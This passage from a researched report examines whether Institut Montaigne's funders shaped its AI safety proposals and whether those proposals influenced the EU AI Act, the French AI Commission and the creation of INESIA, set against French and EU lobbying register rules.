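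The report's chapter on lobbying mentions no new decision on Institut Montaigne. HATVP may have concluded that the institute is not a lobbyist, or it may not have reopened the case. HATVP had to limit its enforcement work for part of 2025 because it was setting up a register of foreign influence without extra resources.

Transparency International France said it was worried by the ruling. It suggested that the government amend the 2017 decree that sets the activity thresholds, to restore what Parliament had intended. Amending the decree probably would not be enough, because the court was interpreting the law, which a decree cannot override. If Parliament wants think tanks to register on the basis of their contacts alone, it will most likely have to amend article 18-2.

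According to CMS, HATVP has proposed counting contacts that officials initiate and requiring reports every six months, among other reforms. More of a think tank's contacts would then count towards the threshold, but HATVP would still have to show that the think tank defended an interest.

### The broader EU definition

Under the EU Transparency Register's guidelines, an activity counts as lobbying if its purpose is to influence EU policy, law or decision-making, whatever the type or goals of the body behind it. The EU has no equivalent of the French interest test. Lobbying under these guidelines can include research, policy papers and communication campaigns as well as meetings.

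| | French register | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The body must defend one | No separate test |
| Minimum activity | Over half of one person's time, or ten contacts in a year | No fixed minimum |
| Research and papers | Do not count without contact with officials | Count if meant to influence EU policy |
| Requests from officials | Replies do not count | Replies to specific requests for facts or expertise do not count |
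| Decisions covered | French | EU |
| Registration | Compulsory | Voluntary, but necessary for some meetings and access |
| Main sanction | Prison or a fine | Removal from the register |

Registration in the EU transparency register is voluntary, but commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, and a body must register before its staff can speak at a public hearing of a European Parliament committee. But the EU has little power over bodies that don't register. The European Court of Auditors' *Registre de transparence de l'UE* (2024) found that some lobbying does not require registration and that the main penalty is removal from the register.

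If Institut Montaigne wrote its 2023 paper to influence the negotiations on the AI Act, the work would count as lobbying under the EU definition. It would not count in France, even if the institute had pressed its proposals on French diplomats in Brussels, because HATVP's guidelines exclude decisions taken at European level. Even a full entry in the French register would therefore omit much of any lobbying on the AI Act. The institute's proposals for a French AI authority and a tax credit for small companies concern French law, so contacts with ministers about them could count in France.

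Submissions the institute makes to the EU under the grant agreement for CHIPDIPLO, its semiconductor project, are also exempt, though a separate attempt to influence EU chip policy would count as lobbying.

### The institute in the registers

The only evidence of an entry in either register is a table that Observatoire des multinationales compiled in about 2023. It shows Institut Montaigne in the EU register but not the French one. The table does not give the EU entry's date, category, or declared budget and staff, or whether the entry mentioned AI.

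If the table is right, the institute accepted a label in Brussels close to the one it was contesting in Paris, since the EU also calls the bodies in its register "interest representatives". This weakens its claim that such a label harms its independence. Its legal position was still consistent, because it could accept that it tried to influence EU policy while denying that it defended a particular interest, which only the French definition requires. The French rules also carry criminal penalties.

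It is unclear whether the institute is currently in either register. Three web searches on 6 December 2026 found no entry page for it, but they did not cover the registers' own databases. The details of an earlier EU entry should be recoverable from the EU's open data portal, which keeps past declarations. LobbyFacts, a project of the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also holds EU register data going back to 2012. Until someone finds an entry, there is no declared figure for what the institute spends on lobbying, but that does not mean it spends nothing.

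## Whether its funders or its reports shaped AI policy

Institut Montaigne's 2023 paper on AI safety proposed rules that would have imposed new duties on Google and Microsoft, which were both paying the institute at the time. Those rules would have benefited other members, mainly auditors and companies that buy AI. French and EU policy later resembled some of the institute's proposals and contradicted others, but other explanations for the resemblances are more likely than the institute's influence.

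### The critics' claim and the institute's reply

Observatoire des multinationales says companies use think tanks mainly to influence which subjects get attention in public debate, which data people rely on and which options they consider. It does not question the personal integrity of the people who work at think tanks.

The institute replies that it caps contributions, so no member pays enough to steer it. A company that pays 68,000 euros a year cannot dictate a report, but researchers who spend a lot of time with companies may still come to see problems the way companies do.

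Funders' influence on a report's framing is hard to test, because every report leaves something out. None of the ten recommendations in Milo Rignell's 2023 paper for the institute dealt with competition, an omission that would have suited Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts appointed by the government in September 2023, did address competition in its report *AI* (2024). It noted that these three companies accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud computing in 2021, and it asked for closer monitoring of market concentration. But Rignell was writing about safety, so the omission proves little, and what he did recommend is better evidence.

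### Who stood to gain from the 2023 paper

The paper's list of Institut Montaigne's members includes Google, Microsoft France, Amazon and IBM France, but not OpenAI, Meta or Mistral AI. Recommendation 7 would have applied the AI Act's high-risk duties, as far as possible, to a few large models from the biggest developers, and would clearly have affected Google and Microsoft. Rignell named their chatbots, along with ChatGPT, as products that their makers could not stop from giving false, violent or biased answers. A think tank working for those two companies would be very unlikely to have written this.

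All four American companies were still members in January 2024 and April 2026, and Meta had also joined by the later date. The four may have valued the institute's events and contacts more than they disliked one report, or they may have thought recommendation 7 had little chance of being adopted.

However, only a small minority of the members developed large models. Many more were banks, insurers and manufacturers that would buy AI from others, and recommendation 7 would have moved some of the work of checking a model from them to its developer. It therefore suited most of the members, but a safety researcher with no interest in their costs could have proposed it too.

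Auditors had a more direct interest. Mazars and PwC, the two firms Rignell named, were members at the time, as were KPMG and the certification company SGS. Rignell wanted the state to learn from trial audits what investment and guidance auditors needed, and he expected start-ups to enter the market. The gain for auditors was limited because, as the paper's appendix explains, makers of many high-risk systems could assess their own products under the draft AI Act, and the trial audits would not have changed that.

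It is harder to tell how much of the research money any member would have received, because the paper does not say which companies would take part. The 100 million euro programme would have let public and private partners pool their resources. Rignell wanted Europe to build on the safety expertise of industrial companies, and members such as Airbus, Renault and Safran are companies of that kind.

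The clearest conflict of interest involved the institute itself. Recommendation 6 called for the state to fund a national campaign promoting online AI courses. Rignell gave three examples, starting with Destination AI, the institute's own course, which he had worked on. His biography at the front of the paper mentions this, but the recommendation does not. The stakes were fairly low, since he was asking for publicity for the course rather than money for the institute. Still, he could easily have repeated the disclosure in the recommendation.

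Later papers also favoured customers and European suppliers over the American technology companies. For example, Institut Montaigne proposed compliance help for French AI companies in 2024 and support for European agent software in 2026. The tax credit it proposed in 2026 could also bring work to consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini.

If the institute favours any of its members, it favours the French companies that use AI and the firms that advise them. But a sincere belief in European technological independence would lead to much the same proposals. The published reports are not enough to tell these two explanations apart, though drafts showing members' comments might be.

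### Whom Rignell consulted

The 2023 paper thanks 36 people from outside the institute. Nine worked for companies on the member list: ABB, ADIT, Airbus, AXA, Ekimetrics, Google, Linedata, Mazars and Roche. Two more worked for La Poste and the insurer MACIF, whose groups were members through other companies. In total, a little under a third of the 36 worked for a member company or another company in its group.

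Academics, public researchers and policy groups supplied more. They included the prominent AI safety researcher Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and two people from The Future Society, which works on AI governance. Recommendation 7 looks closer to their concerns than to Google's. Some of them had interests of their own. For example, Rignell suggested Russell's research centre as a possible partner for the proposed hub on human preferences, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and two Google laboratories.

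Institut Montaigne thanked four Google employees in its January 2024 paper, up from one in its 2023 paper. The 2024 paper was also somewhat more business-friendly. But Rignell still wanted a public body to evaluate the largest models, and wanted to favour Google's French competitors, so there is little sign that the extra access changed his conclusions. Both papers carry a disclaimer that the people thanked do not necessarily share the opinions expressed.

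### Recommendation 7 and the AI Act

Rignell presented recommendation 7 as a way to implement France's own proposal on general-purpose AI, so the institute was partly asking the government to finish its own work.

The government then changed its position, which Agence Europe called a U-turn. On 18 November 2023, during the trilogue (the closing negotiations between the EU institutions), France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against putting rules for foundation models in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines.

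The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. It was closer to recommendation 7 than to the French government's position, but it differed from both:

| | Recommendation 7, April 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Final deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers | High-risk duties "to the extent possible" | Code of conduct and technical sheets | Transparency, plus risk evaluation and management for models with systemic risk |
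| How to pick out the models | A test of how many tasks they can perform | Foundation models in general | For the strictest duties, mainly training above 10^25 operations |
| Enforcement | Binding law | Sanctions only after repeated breaches | Binding law |

The European Parliament probably deserves more credit than Institut Montaigne for the rules on foundation models. It was already insisting on them in November, while the French government was arguing against them. Rignell himself attributed the EU's interest in foundation models to the arrival of ChatGPT and a wish to follow the United States and Britain. The case for the institute's influence is also much weaker because the final deal lacks the generality test, the most distinctive part of his proposal.

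Two of his other proposals, for regulatory sandboxes and for the disclosure of certain AI incidents, are also poor tests of influence, because the draft Act already provided for both. France could therefore have set them up without any influence from the institute's paper.

### The French authority and INESIA

In January 2024 Institut Montaigne proposed an evaluation centre that would later become an independent AI authority. On 17 January, the CSNP (2024), a French advisory body on digital and postal matters that includes members of parliament, also recommended an independent national authority for AI, along with an international AI treaty modelled on the law of the sea or of airspace. Either body may have influenced the other, or both may have picked up ideas that were already circulating.

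Two months later, the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission advised against a single authority. It wanted each market's regulator to supervise AI in that market, because that regulator would know the market best. It thought that concentrating the work in one body would make the French system less resilient and leave the other regulators with less expertise.

This was only a partial rejection, because Rignell had also wanted sector regulators to keep their role. The commission supported shared resources for regulators and stronger, independent auditing, much as he had. But it set aside only 15 million euros over five years for evaluation, or 3 million a year. The 50 to 60 staff Rignell wanted for his centre would probably have cost more than twice that each year.

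France set up an evaluation institute, INESIA, the following year. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, says it was inaugurated on 31 January 2025 and has four members: LNE itself, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital research institute Inria and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. Their task includes studying AI's impact scientifically and from a security angle, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025).

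INESIA looks a lot like the evaluation centre. Rignell had proposed LNE as the centre's host, with support from Inria and ANSSI, and had wanted to bring existing expertise together rather than create another public body. INESIA looks much less like the authority, which Rignell wanted to be independent of government. INESIA has no legal personality of its own and works under the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the secretariat for defence and national security, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*.

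INESIA's choice of members can be explained without the institute's influence. LNE had worked on AI evaluation for more than 15 years, so almost any French plan would have included it. Inria had held agreements with the other three bodies for several years, and had been working with them on evaluation for over a year by the time of its interview. That interview took place after INESIA's launch, so the work may have begun before or after the institute published its proposal. The British and American AI safety institutes also gave France a reason to set up its own.

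One of the two people Inria interviewed was Fabien Le Voyer, whom Rignell thanked in both papers. Le Voyer was France's deputy national coordinator for AI in 2023 and was working on Inria's AI programme by 2024. He may have taken ideas from the institute into government, or he may equally have told Rignell what officials were already planning. In the second case, the resemblance would show the government's influence on the institute.

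### Access to officials

Rignell had good access to the people making French AI policy. For the 2023 paper he consulted Le Voyer, two officials from the enterprise directorate and Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator. For the 2024 paper, Institut Montaigne also thanked an adviser to President Macron on global affairs, the digital minister's chief of staff and the head of AI at the data protection authority. These acknowledgements are the best direct evidence that officials talked to the institute while it was preparing its proposals, but they do not show that officials later acted on the proposals.

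The institute also knew the government's AI commission well. Five of its 15 members appear in the acknowledgements of one or both papers, including its co-chair Anne Bouverot. The commission still advised against a single authority, and its discussion of evaluation does not mention the institute. One of the five, Joëlle Barral, worked at Google DeepMind, so Google could reach the commission without going through a think tank.

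Stronger evidence may exist in parliamentary reports, which list the people interviewed, or in meeting records. The European Commission and members of the European Parliament publish many of their meetings with outside organisations. A meeting with one of the Parliament's AI Act negotiators in autumn 2023, for example, would be better evidence of the institute's influence than any similarity between texts, as would a citation in the French government's preparatory papers for INESIA. It is also unclear whether the institute helped shape the AI Action Summit in Paris, or whether its staff went on to government jobs in AI.

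Rignell's framing of AI as a possible threat to humanity did not win over the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, although critics expect think tanks to have most influence through framing. The commission wrote that today's systems would not end humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some". It proposed spending far more on using AI than on evaluating it, including 2.6 billion euros to spread AI tools through the economy and promote European ones. Two years later, the institute was also writing about adoption and European suppliers, having moved towards the commission's position on this subject.
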